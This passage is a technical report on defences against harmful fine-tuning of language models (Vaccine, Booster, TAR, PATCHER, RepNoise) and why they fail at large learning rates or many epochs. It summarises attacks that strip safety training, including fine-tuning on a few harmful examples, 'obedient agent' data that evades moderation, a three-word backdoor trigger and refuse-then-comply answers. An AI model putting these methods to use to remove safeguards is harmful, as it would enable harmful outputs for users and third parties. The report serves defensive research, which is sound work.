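# Defences against harmful fine-tuning, and why they fail at large learning rates or over many epochs

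## How fine-tuning removes safety training, and how the damage is measured

Harmful fine-tuning is further training on partly or wholly harmful data that makes a safety-trained language model comply with harmful requests. The person doing the training may intend this, or may not know that the data contains anything harmful. Researchers have proposed dozens of defences since 2023, but many stop working when the fine-tuning uses a larger learning rate, which changes the model faster, or runs for longer. Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024) called this the hyper-parameter sensitivity issue in *Antidote*. A hyper-parameter is any training setting that a person chooses.

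A chat model goes through two stages of training before any user customises it. In pre-training, it learns to predict text from an enormous collection that includes harmful material, much of it from the web. In alignment, the provider trains it to refuse harmful requests. One method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce given answers, here safe answers to harmful questions. Another is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of answer that people prefer. In the later fine-tuning stage, someone trains the aligned model on their own data to make it better at a task such as answering medical questions or handling a company's support tickets.

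Safety alignment leaves most of what a model learned in pre-training in place. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, calls this alignment "a delicate veil". The survey gives two reasons why providers usually don't repair the damage by repeating the safety training after every user's fine-tuning run. The alignment dataset is large, so each request would need a lot of extra computation, and the extra training may damage the skill the user wanted.

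### Who runs the fine-tuning

Most of the defence literature assumes that a user uploads data and a provider fine-tunes the model and keeps it on its own servers. In the survey's version of this setting, the user controls only the data. The provider chooses the training method and hyper-parameters, may filter the upload, and decides whether to deploy the result. Huang and colleagues imagine a malicious user who wants to get the provider into legal trouble, but they think careless users are more common.

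Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it on anything, at any setting, without a provider's oversight. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 such models, five of them with published defences, against nine kinds of tampering, and tried 40 hyper-parameter configurations for each pairing of model and attack. For every model, the worst attack raised harmfulness above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 and lowered the score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by at most a tenth.

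Researchers disagree about whether this second setting is worth defending. The survey is pessimistic because a user with the weights can always train harder, and it questions whether a provider is responsible for a model that somebody else has trained and deployed. Hossain and colleagues consider it the pressing case because nobody can withdraw or supervise the copies. Developers do take it seriously as a worst case. For *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (August 2025), OpenAI fine-tuned its own gpt-oss model for dangerous biology and hacking tasks to see how capable it could become.

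The provider setting now applies to fewer users because OpenAI is phasing out its fine-tuning service. On May 7, 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organisations that were new to the service. On July 2, it cut off those that had not recently used a fine-tuned model, and on January 6, 2027, it will stop accepting new jobs from its remaining customers. Managed fine-tuning is still available elsewhere; the software company Tessl lists Google's Gemini through Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock.

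### The first demonstrations

Several groups found the problem in autumn 2023. The best-known experiments are in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, by Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), who attacked GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service and Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights Meta had released. They trained each model on 10, 50 or 100 harmful questions with harmful answers, then gave it 330 other harmful instructions and had GPT-4 grade the replies for harmfulness from 1 to 5. GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies got the most harmful grade on 1.8% of the instructions before the attack and on 88.8% after five passes through ten examples, which cost under 20 cents. Llama-2's rate rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten examples and to about 80% with fifty.

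Fine-tuning on data that looks harmless can also remove safety training. Qi and colleagues wrote ten innocuous conversations in which the assistant takes on the identity of an "absolutely obedient agent", and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none of them. Ten passes through these conversations raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate to 87.3%. A single pass through Alpaca, a popular set of ordinary instructions and answers, raised the rate to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.1% for Llama-2, though damage from benign data varies considerably with the training settings.

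### Steps, epochs and how far the weights can move

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Each training step uses a small group of examples, called a batch, to calculate how each weight should change to reduce the model's error on those examples, then changes all the weights a little. The learning rate scales the size of these changes, and an epoch is one full pass through the training data.

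*Antidote* uses 5,000 examples and 20 epochs by default. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026), which compares several defences, uses batches of 10. At that batch size, *Antidote*'s default run would take 500 steps per epoch, or 10,000 in total.

How far can a single weight travel in that time? Nearly all of this research uses Adam or its variant AdamW as the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight changes. For every weight, Adam keeps a running average of recent gradients (a gradient gives the direction and steepness of the error as that weight changes) and divides it by the square root of a running average of their squares. Gradients that all agree give a quotient of about 1, and gradients that conflict give less. Multiplying by the learning rate therefore yields a move of roughly the learning rate at most, however large the gradients are. A lone large gradient after a long quiet spell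 can produce a step about three times as big, but over a long run the average stays under the limit. So:

total movement of one weight ≲ learning rate × number of steps

| Learning rate | Steps | Cap on movement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 (1e-5) | 10,000 | about 0.1 |
| 0.0001 (1e-4) | 10,000 | about 1 |

This is a loose upper bound, because a weight reaches it only if its gradient points the same way for all 10,000 steps. If the direction flipped at random, the moves would mostly cancel and the net distance would be nearer 0.001 and 0.01. The calculation also assumes a constant learning rate (a schedule that falls steadily to zero halves the bound) and leaves out weight decay, a slight pull towards zero that AdamW applies separately. Even so, multiplying either the learning rate or the number of epochs by ten raises the bound tenfold, which is why this report considers the two settings together.

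The bound covers whichever numbers the optimiser actually trains. In full-parameter fine-tuning those are the model's own weights. Most of the defence papers instead use LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. For each large weight matrix, LoRA learns two thin ones, B and A, and adds their product, multiplied by a constant, to the original. The caps of 0.1 and 1 then apply to the entries of B and A. Since B starts at zero and A at small random values, the change to any one entry of the large matrix can be at most

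α × c × (a + c)

where c is the cap from the table, a is the largest starting value in A, and α is LoRA's scaling setting. Because c appears twice, a tenfold rise in the learning rate lifts this ceiling by somewhere between ten and a hundred times.

The damage depends on more than how far the weights move, though, as the Llama-2 attack shows. It trained on ten examples in a single batch for five epochs, which makes five steps. At the learning rate of 5e-5 that Qi and colleagues used, no weight could have moved much more than 0.00025, which is 400 times less than the smaller cap in the table. Yet the model went from refusing almost everything to giving the worst grade of answer half the time. Every step pointed in a harmful direction, and the attack could move all seven billion weights at once.

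Users' data is rarely all harmful, so researchers mix harmful examples into an ordinary task and report the poison ratio, the share of harmful examples in the fine-tuning data. In *Antidote*'s test of SFT with no defence, the first 5% of poison accounted for most of the increase in unsafe answers. The share of unsafe answers was 52.3% with clean data, 76.7% with 5% poison (250 of 5,000 examples), and 80.2% with 50%.

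### What the scores count, and what they miss

The harmful score is the percentage of answers to unseen harmful prompts that a moderation model flags as unsafe. Huang and colleagues compute it over 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a large collection of questions and answers with safety labels. In the survey's check of the moderation model, it classified 7.71% of harmful items as harmless and 3.64% of harmless items as harmful.

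A high starting score can mislead readers more than false alarms do. In *Antidote*, the undefended model already has a harmful score of 52.8 at a learning rate of 1e-7, which is too low for it to learn much. False alarms of a few percent can't explain a score that high. The more likely explanation is that the paper's own safety training (SFT on 5,000 safe answers, applied to a Llama-2 model that had none before) was never very strong. The baseline for scores from this setup is therefore about 50, so a defence that ends at 60 has kept most of the safety the model started with.

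Attack success rate is the percentage of harmful prompts that the model answers harmfully, as decided by a judge model or by keyword matching. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) counts every answer that doesn't trigger a refusal detector as a successful attack, even if the answer is gibberish. The opposite error is also possible. The survey describes an attack called NOICE, which trains the model to open with a refusal and then comply anyway, and a detector that looks for stock refusal phrases could score such answers as safe. *Safety Offset Learning* also reports a judge's grade from 1 to 5, which helps, but the average grade can be low even when some answers are very harmful. After three epochs on the obedient-agent data, GPT-3.5 Turbo's mean grade was 1.32, although 7.3% of its answers got a 5.

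All these measures can miss damage if the test prompts don't trigger it. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples whose prompts ended in three "magic words", together with 100 examples of refusals to harmful prompts without those words. On a standard safety test, 4.2% of the model's answers got the worst grade, but this rose to 63.3% when the three words were added to each prompt.

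Fine-tuning that removes refusals can also damage the model's general abilities, leaving it of little use to an attacker, and a safety score alone will not show this. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) measured Alibaba's Qwen3, protected by a defence called VAA, throughout training at a high learning rate. Harmfulness rose to 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, while the capability score dropped from 0.455 to 0.255. Testing only the final model would have missed the peak. Without the capability score, someone might also have credited the defence with the later fall in harmfulness, which was partly due to the model's general decline. To account for lost capability, *TamperBench* sets a limit of a 10% loss on MMLU-Pro. Its safety measure, StrongREJECT, scores how specific and convincing an answer is, as well as whether the model complies.

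Fine-tune accuracy, the usual measure on the user's side, is accuracy on the task the user wanted the model to learn. It does not reveal lost safety, and it stayed between 93.7% and 95.9% throughout the poison-ratio test above. It can also understate how much a defence interferes with learning. That test used SST2, which asks whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. Undefended training reaches 92.2% on SST2 with 100 examples and 95.2% with 5,000, so a defence could block most learning and barely lower accuracy. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems on which the same model's accuracy ranges from about 4% to a little over 23%, is a much better test of this interference.

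### Where a defence can act

Researchers group defences by the training stage at which they act. The stage determines what the defender has to control, and therefore which of the two settings the defence suits.

| Stage | What the defender must control | What it is assumed to hold | Possible with open weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | The text collection | A way to recognise harmful text | Yes |
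| Alignment | The safety training | Safe answers to harmful questions, often harmful answers as well | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | The user's training run | The aligned model, safety data or a harm detector, depending on the method | No |
| After fine-tuning | The model between training and deployment | Harmful examples, or an aligned and an unaligned copy of the model | No |

Alignment-stage defences are applied before users get access to the model and are meant to make it harder to corrupt. Vaccine needs only safe answers to harmful questions. RepNoise, TAR and Booster also need harmful answers, which they use to erase harmful knowledge or to simulate an attack. With open weights, the defender cannot intervene after training, which is why Hossain and colleagues concentrate on this group.

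Defences at the fine-tuning stage are more varied. LDIFS penalises the model for drifting from its aligned state, and Lisa combines a similar penalty with regular retraining on the safety data. Other methods change the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) or filter the uploaded data. A provider can impose any of these on its own servers, but an attacker with a downloaded model will leave them out. The same is true of repairs after fine-tuning, such as *Antidote*, which uses 2,000 harmful examples to find the weights most involved in harmful answers and sets them to zero.

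The assumption about harmful data favours the defender more than it seems to. The survey requires the defender's harmful examples to differ from the attacker's, and the experiments comply, but usually only by using different rows of the same dataset. In *Antidote*, the safety data, the attacker's harmful examples, the defender's harmful examples and the test prompts all come from BeaverTails. A real provider would have to guess what kind of harm a user's data contains, and these experiments give little evidence of how well a defence works when the guess is wrong.

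## Safety training against simulated attacks: Vaccine, Booster, TAR and PATCHER

An alignment-stage defence has to prepare a model for a training run that the defender may never see. One way to do this is to simulate the attack during safety training. The defender disturbs the model much as harmful fine-tuning would, and trains it to withstand the disturbance. Vaccine simulates the least, with a single small shift in the model's activations. Booster simulates one step of harmful training, TAR 64 steps and PATCHER several hundred, while real fine-tuning often runs for thousands of steps.

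### Vaccine: one shift in the activations

Activations are the numbers that each layer of a model passes to the next. In *Vaccine*, Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) compared a model's activations on the same safety examples before and after fine-tuning. The activations drifted further when the user's data contained more harmful examples, and the researchers suspected that this embedding drift broke the safety training.

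A single layer shows how a change in weights becomes a change in activations. Suppose the layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, and fine-tuning adds ΔW to that matrix. The output changes from Wx to Wx + ΔWx, so the next layer receives the old activation plus an extra vector, ε = ΔWx. A defender can't know ΔW before the user's data arrives, but can train the model to answer safely under the most damaging ε of a given size. Vaccine's objective is

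min over w, max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ, of (1/N) Σᵢ L(w, ε; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here w stands for the weights, xᵢ for a harmful question, yᵢ for a safe answer to it, and L for the model's loss (its error) on that answer. The perturbation ε contains one vector for each layer, and ρ limits their combined size. The inner maximisation finds the perturbation that raises L the most. The outer minimisation looks for weights that keep L low under that perturbation.

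Solving the inner problem exactly would be slow, so Vaccine treats the loss as a straight-line function of ε. If g_l is the gradient of the loss with respect to layer l's activations, the loss rises by about Σ ε_l · g_l. A sum like this is largest when ε points the same way as the gradient, which gives a closed formula:

ε_l = ρ g_l / ‖(g₁, …, g_L)‖

The denominator covers all L layers together, so the layers with the steepest gradients get most of the allowance.

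Each training step takes two passes through the model. The first computes the gradients g_l. The second adds the perturbation to the activations and then computes the weight update. On Llama-2-7B, the second pass roughly doubled the time per step, from 0.37 to 0.73 seconds, but hardly changed memory use. Computing a perturbation only once every 100 steps removed nearly all of the extra time, and the harmful score rose only from 50.4 to 51.0, compared with 59.2 for SFT.

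Random noise worked much less well than Vaccine's calculated perturbation. Noise strong enough to lower the harmful score to 53.6 also cut accuracy on SST2 to 69.6%, while Vaccine reached a harmful score of 46.2 with 92.8% accuracy. A follow-up, T-Vaccine, perturbs only selected layers, which saves enough memory to run the safety training on a consumer graphics card such as the RTX 4090.

In the original test of Vaccine, Huang and colleagues aligned Llama-2-7B on 2,000 safe answers, then fine-tuned it with LoRA on 1,000 examples, mostly from SST2. Fine-tuning ran for 20 epochs in batches of five, or 4,000 steps, at a learning rate of 1e-5. When 5% of the examples were harmful, the harmful score was 42.8 for Vaccine and 52.6 for SFT, the widest gap in that comparison. When 20% were harmful, the scores were 56.6 and 60.0. Vaccine was already 6.2 points ahead when the user's data was clean,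 so well over half of its best margin did not come from resisting harmful examples. Its lead was also small on GSM8K (65.0 against 68.4), where fine-tuning ran for 50 epochs on several thousand examples, although the change of task may explain part of that.

Huang and colleagues chose a learning rate of 1e-5 because a larger one made the harmful data do more damage without improving accuracy on the user's task. That is a good reason for a provider to keep the rate low, but it also means that Huang's team first tested Vaccine against a comparatively weak attack. They used the same learning rate to test Booster.

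### Booster: one step of harmful training

Vaccine uses no harmful answers, so it has to guess the direction of the damage from the safety loss alone. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, gave the defender harmful questions with harmful answers, and used them to calculate the direction in which harmful training would push the weights. Booster's objective is

min over w of f(w) + λ [h(w) − h(w − α ∇h(w)/‖∇h(w)‖)]

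where f is the loss on safe answers and h is the loss on harmful ones. The vector ∇h(w)/‖∇h(w)‖ has length 1, so the second h is the harmful loss after one harmful training step of length α. The square bracket is therefore the amount by which that step lowers the harmful loss, and λ sets how heavily to penalise it. The default values are λ = 5 and α = 0.1.

An exact gradient of this objective would require second derivatives, which are very expensive to compute for a large model, so Booster leaves them out. With w′ for the weights after the simulated step and η for the learning rate, each update is

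w ← w − η [∇f(w) + λ (∇h(w) − ∇h(w′))]

The three gradients need three passes, and alignment took 1.86 hours instead of 0.54.

Booster slows harmful learning, but it leaves the model closer to giving harmful answers at the start of fine-tuning. Before alignment, Llama-2-7B's loss on the harmful data was 1.58. SFT raised it to 3.92, which made harmful answers much less likely, while Booster raised it only to 1.74. But during fine-tuning on partly harmful data, the SFT model's harmful loss dropped quickly, and after 2,000 steps it was well below the Booster model's. A defence that works by slowing the fall in harmful loss should weaken as training gets longer or the steps get larger.

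The original results fit that expectation. Huang and colleagues aligned Llama-2-7B on 5,000 safe and 5,000 harmful answers, then fine-tuned it with LoRA at a learning rate of 1e-5 for 20 epochs in batches of ten. SFT had a harmful score of only 1.3 after fine-tuning on clean data, so the safety training was much stronger than in the Vaccine test. With 10% harmful data in 1,000 SST2 examples, Booster scored 8.3 and SFT 33.7, with almost identical accuracy on the user's task. The researchers then varied the number of examples but kept the number of epochs fixed, so a larger dataset also meant more steps.

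| Fine-tuning examples | Steps | SFT harmful score | Vaccine harmful score | Booster harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,000 | 13.6 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 33.7 | 28.3 | 8.3 |
| 1,500 | 3,000 | 63.9 | 53.6 | 20.1 |
| 2,000 | 4,000 | 74.0 | 66.7 | 33.6 |
| 2,500 | 5,000 | 75.3 | 73.8 | 50.9 |

At 5,000 steps Vaccine gave almost no protection, and half of Booster's answers were unsafe. The number of harmful examples also rose from 50 to 250, so we can't separate its effect from that of the extra steps. Another of Booster's tests suggests that steps matter on their own. Its test on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, had only 700 training examples and ran for 100 epochs, or 7,000 steps. Booster's harmful score was 36.7 and SFT's was 40.7, the smallest gap among the four tasks tested. The task differed too, but Booster also did worse in a later comparison when the epochs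 rose from 10 to 100.

Combining Vaccine and Booster helped only a little. In a version of the test with 500 safe answers for alignment, the harmful score after fine-tuning on 2,500 examples was 71.8 with Booster alone and 68.7 with both.

Booster's simulated step has a length of 0.1, measured across all the trained weights together. That is roughly as long as two or three real steps, and the run has 2,000. This estimate assumes that LoRA of rank 32, the setting in this test, adapts two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices in each of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers. LoRA would then train about 17 million numbers, and an Adam step that moved every one of them by the full 1e-5 would have a length of about 0.04.

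Making the simulated step longer does not solve the problem. Harmful scores were 4.7 with α = 0.01 and 8.3 with α = 0.1, but 72.4 with α = 0.5, far worse than with no defence. Huang and colleagues suggest that such a large step makes the optimisation unstable and no longer resembles real harmful training. The second explanation is plausible because a gradient gives the steepest direction only at one point, and real training recalculates it at every step. One long straight jump can therefore end up somewhere that training would never go.

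### TAR: a short attack inside every training step

A closer imitation of an attack would follow the curve, taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient each time. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, did this in TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. They had in mind an attacker who has downloaded the model and can update all of its weights. TAR's objective is

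min over θ of λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

where θ stands for the model's weights, attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack, and E for the average over several kinds of attack. L_TR measures how far the attack has succeeded. L_retain protects the model's ordinary abilities, by penalising errors on harmless text and changes in the activations that such text produces.

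TAR starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. At each training step, it fine-tunes the model on harmful data for 64 steps, measures L_TR at points along the way, and then updates the pre-attack weights to lower L_TR. Like Booster, it leaves out second derivatives. It computes the gradient of L_TR at the attacked weights and applies it to the pre-attack weights, as if changing them would change the attacked weights by the same amount.

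To suppress dangerous knowledge, TAR uses an L_TR that maximises entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its predictions over all possible next words. This kept the attacker's loss high throughout the simulated attack. Tamirisa and colleagues found that maximising the attacker's training loss directly raised it for the first few attack steps but left it low afterwards. Huang and colleagues tried something similar while developing Booster, and the model collapsed into repeating a single word. To protect refusals, TAR uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to make one answer more likely than another.

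TAR's best results are in removing knowledge. The researchers tried to remove expert knowledge related to biological weapons from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then attacked the model in 26 ways, usually by training all the weights for 500 steps at a learning rate of 2e-5 or 4e-5. The attacks simulated during TAR's training used the same two learning rates. The undefended model answered 70.5% of multiple-choice questions on the subject correctly. With TAR, accuracy was 28.1% before the attacks and averaged 35.2% after them, where random guessing would give 25%. With RMU, an earlier method for removing knowledge, accuracy recovered to 64.9%. TAR also reduced accuracy on questions about other subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%.

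Refusals were much harder to protect. Five attacks trained the model on 541 harmful conversations for ten epochs, which took only about 170 to 340 steps depending on the batch size, at learning rates from 1e-5 to 4e-5. Afterwards, the average attack success rate on a set of jailbreak prompts was 63.9% for TAR and 72.5% for the ordinary refusal-trained model. TAR had also made the model easier to jailbreak before these attacks, with a success rate of 31.4% against 14.7% for the refusal-trained model.

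Tamirisa and colleagues tried simulated attacks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, and each increase kept the attacker's loss high for more of a real 1,000-step attack. The protection lasted eight times as long as the simulation, but it was hard to predict when it would end. In five 1,000-step attacks that differed only in the order of the data, the loss stayed high for the first 500 steps and then varied widely from run to run. A software fault hid this variation in the first version of the experiment by making the test attacks reuse data orders from TAR's training.

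TAR's protection also depends on which attacks it simulates. An early version was weak against training that combined a stage on harmless text with a stage on harmful text, which restored accuracy on the dangerous questions to 58.7%. After the researchers added a 64-step attack of this type to the simulations, 500-step attacks restored accuracy only to 29.7%. Protection was still uneven against LoRA and against some learning rates that the simulations had not included.

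### PATCHER: a long attack, used many times

TAR runs a new attack for every training step, so a longer simulation makes every step dearer. PATCHER, the method in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), spreads the cost by using each attack many times. It works in rounds:

1. Copy the current model, with weights θ, and fine-tune the copy on harmful data for 300 steps.
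2. Subtract the original weights from the copy's weights. The difference, δ, is the attack vector.
3. Train the original model for 1,000 steps to give safe answers, both with its weights as they are and with δ added to them.
4. Repeat with the new weights, for 15 rounds in total.

The loss in the third step is

α L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) L(θ)

where L is the loss on safe answers to harmful questions. The default α of 0.5 gives the two halves equal weight. Raising α improved the defence, but at α = 1 the training became unstable and could leave a model that wrote incoherent answers.

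In 15 rounds, PATCHER takes 15,000 defensive steps and 4,500 attacking steps. Running a new 300-step attack for every defensive step would have required 4.5 million attacking steps. On the small model used for most of the tests, PATCHER took 2.25 hours to train, compared with 1 hour for SFT and 2.5 hours for TAR. A parallel version, which runs the attack and the defence on separate processors, took 1.55 hours and gave similar protection in most tests.

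### The gap between simulated and real training

In all four methods, the defender trains against a small displacement and the user's training then produces a larger one.

| Method | Simulated attack | Real fine-tuning in the original test |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | One bounded shift in activations | LoRA, 4,000 steps at 1e-5 |
| Booster | One step of length 0.1 | LoRA, 2,000 steps at 1e-5 |
| TAR (knowledge) | 64 steps at 2e-5 or 4e-5 | Mostly full-parameter, 500 steps at up to 4e-5 |
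| PATCHER | 300 steps at 1e-5 | Full-parameter, 2,000 steps at 1e-5 |

Under the rule from the previous section, a weight moves by at most about the learning rate times the number of steps. PATCHER's simulated attack can therefore move a weight by at most about 0.003, while the real attack in its main test can move it by up to 0.02. If the attacker raises the learning rate to 5e-5, the limit becomes 0.1, more than 30 times that of the simulated attack.

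The PATCHER paper derives a formula for part of this problem. Let L₋ be the attacker's loss, L₊ the safety loss, and z_T(θ) the weights after T steps of harmful training from θ at learning rate η. The defender wants a low safety loss after the real attack, L₊(z_T(θ)) with T = T_test. The true gradient of this loss with respect to θ depends on every step of the attack. The defender approximates it with the gradient of L₊ at the weights where a simulated attack of T_train steps ends, which takes less compute. The relative error σ is the distance between the approximate and true gradients, divided by the length of the true gradient. If σ is below 1, a small enough gradient-descent step using the approximation will lower the safety loss after the real attack.

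Proposition 1 says that

σ ≤ η [M₋ T_test + M₊ G (T_test − T_train)] + O(η²)

The constants M₋ and M₊ limit how fast the gradients of the two losses can change as the weights move. G limits how large the attacker's gradient can be relative to the safety gradient. O(η²) stands for terms that become negligible when the learning rate is small.

The two parts of the bracket, both multiplied by the learning rate, have separate causes. The first comes from assuming that a change in the starting weights produces an equal change in the attacked weights. Each step of a real attack alters that change slightly, so the error grows with T_test, and it remains even if the simulation is as long as the attack. The second part comes from stopping the simulation early. It shrinks as T_train approaches T_test, which is why simulating more steps helps.

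The proof also gives a version without the approximation:

σ ≤ (1 − ηM₋)^(−T_test) × (1 − ηM₊G)^(−(T_test − T_train)) − 1

This grows roughly exponentially. Even with a full-length simulation, it passes 1 when η × M₋ × T_test reaches about 0.69, and beyond that the bound no longer guarantees that the defender's training steps help. Doubling the learning rate halves the number of attack steps for which the guarantee holds.

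The proposition makes the strong assumptions that the simulated and real attacks use the same harmful data, the same learning rate and plain gradient descent, and that the simulation is no longer than the attack. Both losses must also be smooth along the whole path, and η must be below both 1/M₋ and 1/(M₊G). In the experiments, however, both attacks use the AdamW optimiser and random batches, and the real one mixes mathematics problems with harmful examples that the defender has not seen. The proposition does not cover a user who picks a higher learning rate than the defender simulated. It also gives only an upper limit on the error in a gradient, and a large error there need not produce an unsafe model. Without values for M₋, M₊ and G, nobody can use it to predict the learning rate at which a particular model's defence will fail. It does give a reason to expect that longer simulations will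 strengthen the defence and that higher learning rates will weaken it.

Proposition 2 bounds the extra error from reusing an attack vector δ, which arises because training moves the model away from the weights at which δ was computed. For a simulation of the right length T and a vector reused for k steps, this error is at most about η² M₋ M₊ T k. Since η is small, η² is much smaller, so moderate reuse should add little error. In practice, attack success on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, was 8.8% with reuse for 200 steps, 11.0% for 500 and 18.2% for 1,000. The main experiments use 1,000, which reduces computation but weakens the defence.

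### How PATCHER performed

Most of the tests use Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba that the researchers first trained to follow ordinary instructions. After safety training, they attacked the model by fine-tuning all of its weights for 2,000 steps, with a learning rate of 1e-5 and a batch size of four. The data contained 200 harmful examples from BeaverTails and 800 problems from GSM8K, so the run amounted to eight epochs. They repeated each attack with five random seeds and counted an answer as harmful only if the judge, Qwen3-Max, gave it the top score of 5. The table shows the mean attack success rate and standard deviation on three sets of harmful prompts.

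| Prompt set | SFT | Vaccine | Booster | TAR | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 56.0 ± 2.3% | 72.6 ± 5.1% | 57.4 ± 6.4% | 91.2 ± 4.2% | 18.2 ± 4.6% |
| BeaverTails | 38.8 ± 3.0% | 48.5 ± 3.4% | 43.4 ± 3.9% | 79.6 ± 2.0% | 18.1 ± 3.4% |
| HEx-PHI | 58.6 ± 2.4% | 71.7 ± 3.2% | 63.9 ± 6.6% | 93.5 ± 0.0% | 26.5 ± 0.4% |

Under full-parameter training, Vaccine and TAR did clearly worse than having no defence, and Booster did no better. PATCHER cut attack success by more than half on every set.

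TAR's result should be interpreted with some caution because PATCHER's developers had to adapt the method. They gave the tamper-resistance loss a weight of 4.0 instead of the 0.1 used in the original refusal experiment, ran the simulated attacks in batches of 4 instead of 64, and started from a model without prior safety training. They also attacked the Llama-3-8B model released by TAR's developers. Its attack success rate was lower than SFT's on AdvBench (80.8% against 90.7%) and HEx-PHI (76.2% against 91.3%), but higher on BeaverTails. PATCHER did better than the released TAR model on all three, though attacks on PATCHER still succeeded 56.4% of the time on AdvBench with this larger model.

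The choice of judge matters even more. Averaged over the three prompt sets, attack success against PATCHER was 59% lower than against SFT when Qwen3-Max was the judge. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* also reports results from four other judge models, and with those the reduction was only 22% to 27%. PATCHER still had the lowest average under every judge, so the evidence that it reduces attack success is stronger than the evidence for how much. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as judge, attack success on AdvBench was 29.2% for SFT and 20.5% for PATCHER, with a standard deviation of 8.2 points for PATCHER. To check Qwen3-Max, the researchers asked one student to label 650 answers. Depending on the prompt set, the student agreed that 74% to 81% of the answers with a top score were harmful.

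Longer simulations gave better protection, as Proposition 1 would suggest. PATCHER gave little protection with 50 simulated steps, improved quickly as the number rose to 300, and gained less from further increases. The researchers attribute the smaller gains to the simulated and real attacks using different data, which makes their paths diverge, so that simulating more steps doesn't help much.

PATCHER worked best against small fine-tuning datasets and weakened as they grew. Its developers think larger datasets produce noisier training paths, some of which lead in directions the attack vectors never covered. Longer training on a dataset of fixed size weakened the defence much less. PATCHER's lead over SFT stayed about the same as the number of steps rose. Averaged over the lengths tested, its attack success rate was lower than SFT's by 51.4% on AdvBench, 40.5% on BeaverTails and 44.1% on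 HEx-PHI.

Raising the learning rate closed most of the gap. The next table shows attack success averaged over the three prompt sets, again with full-parameter training. The PATCHER paper reports no spread across seeds for the three higher rates.

| Learning rate | SFT | Vaccine | Booster | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e-5 | 51.1% | 64.3% | 54.9% | 20.9% |
| 2e-5 | 57.3% | 64.9% | 58.3% | 44.7% |
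| 5e-5 | 79.9% | 68.3% | 82.4% | 64.4% |
| 1e-4 | 70.2% | 77.3% | 69.7% | 59.1% |

The attack success rate against PATCHER doubled when the learning rate was twice the value the defender had simulated. At 5e-5, nearly two-thirds of harmful requests succeeded, and PATCHER was only about four points better than Vaccine. The small improvement at 1e-4 may mean such fast training damaged the model's ability to answer at all, as happened to the VAA model described earlier, but there is no capability score to confirm this.

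The bound in Proposition 1 depends on the product of learning rate and attack length, which makes the two almost interchangeable in theory, but they are not interchangeable in these experiments. A likely reason is that extra passes over the same 1,000 examples stop moving the model very far once it has learned them, because the gradients then conflict more often and successive steps cancel out. A higher learning rate enlarges every step, including the early ones that all point the same way.

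The same dependence on the learning rate is even clearer with LoRA. At 1e-5 and rank 32, average attack success was 16.5% for Vaccine, 1.3% for SFT, 0.7% for PATCHER and 0.4% for Booster. Because the SFT rate was already close to zero, a defence could hardly improve on it at that setting. At 5e-5, the rates were 67.5% for SFT and 61.0% for PATCHER.

Training a model to resist changes in its weights can also hinder useful fine-tuning. After LoRA training at a learning rate of 1e-5, the Booster model solved 8.0% of GSM8K problems, compared with 16.0% for SFT. PATCHER solved 16.6%, about the same as SFT, but it reached 29.6% when training could change all the weights. Some of a defence's apparent strength under LoRA may therefore come from the model learning everything more slowly.

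An attacker can also change the training objective. PATCHER simulates attacks that train the model to reproduce harmful answers. When the researchers instead began the attack with DPO, which made harmful answers more likely and refusals less likely, PATCHER's lead over SFT nearly disappeared. The average attack success rate was 44.6% for PATCHER and 46.8% for SFT in one version, and 42.1% for PATCHER and 40.7% for SFT in another.

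The PATCHER paper proposes simulating a wider range of learning rates, optimisers and training losses. TAR's improvement against two-stage attacks is some evidence that this would help against the attacks included in the simulation. Higher learning rates may be the hardest to add because they make the simulated displacement larger. Both Booster and PATCHER became unstable when the simulation settings were too aggressive (a long step for Booster, α = 1 for PATCHER).

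## Removing the internal traces of harmful content: RepNoise

RepNoise, short for Representation Noising, aims to remove harmful information from a model's activations so that harmful fine-tuning has as little as possible to build on. It does not simulate an attack. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Representation Noising*, starting from evidence that ordinary safety training suppresses harmful material inside a model without deleting it. On this view, the activations still carry detailed information about harmful answers even when the model refuses to give them, so a short fine-tuning run only has to reconnect that information to the output. Without that information, an attacker would have to teach the model the material afresh. The researchers intended the method for models with open weights, so the defender has to apply it before release.

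### Three loss terms

Let X be a piece of harmful text, Z the activations it produces in some layer, and Y the model's prediction of the next words. The mutual information I(X; Z) measures how much the activations reveal about the text. It is zero if the activations would look the same whatever the text was. Since the text affects the prediction only through the activations,

I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; Z)

and lowering the right-hand side limits how well the model can predict harmful text. RepNoise tries to do this by minimising

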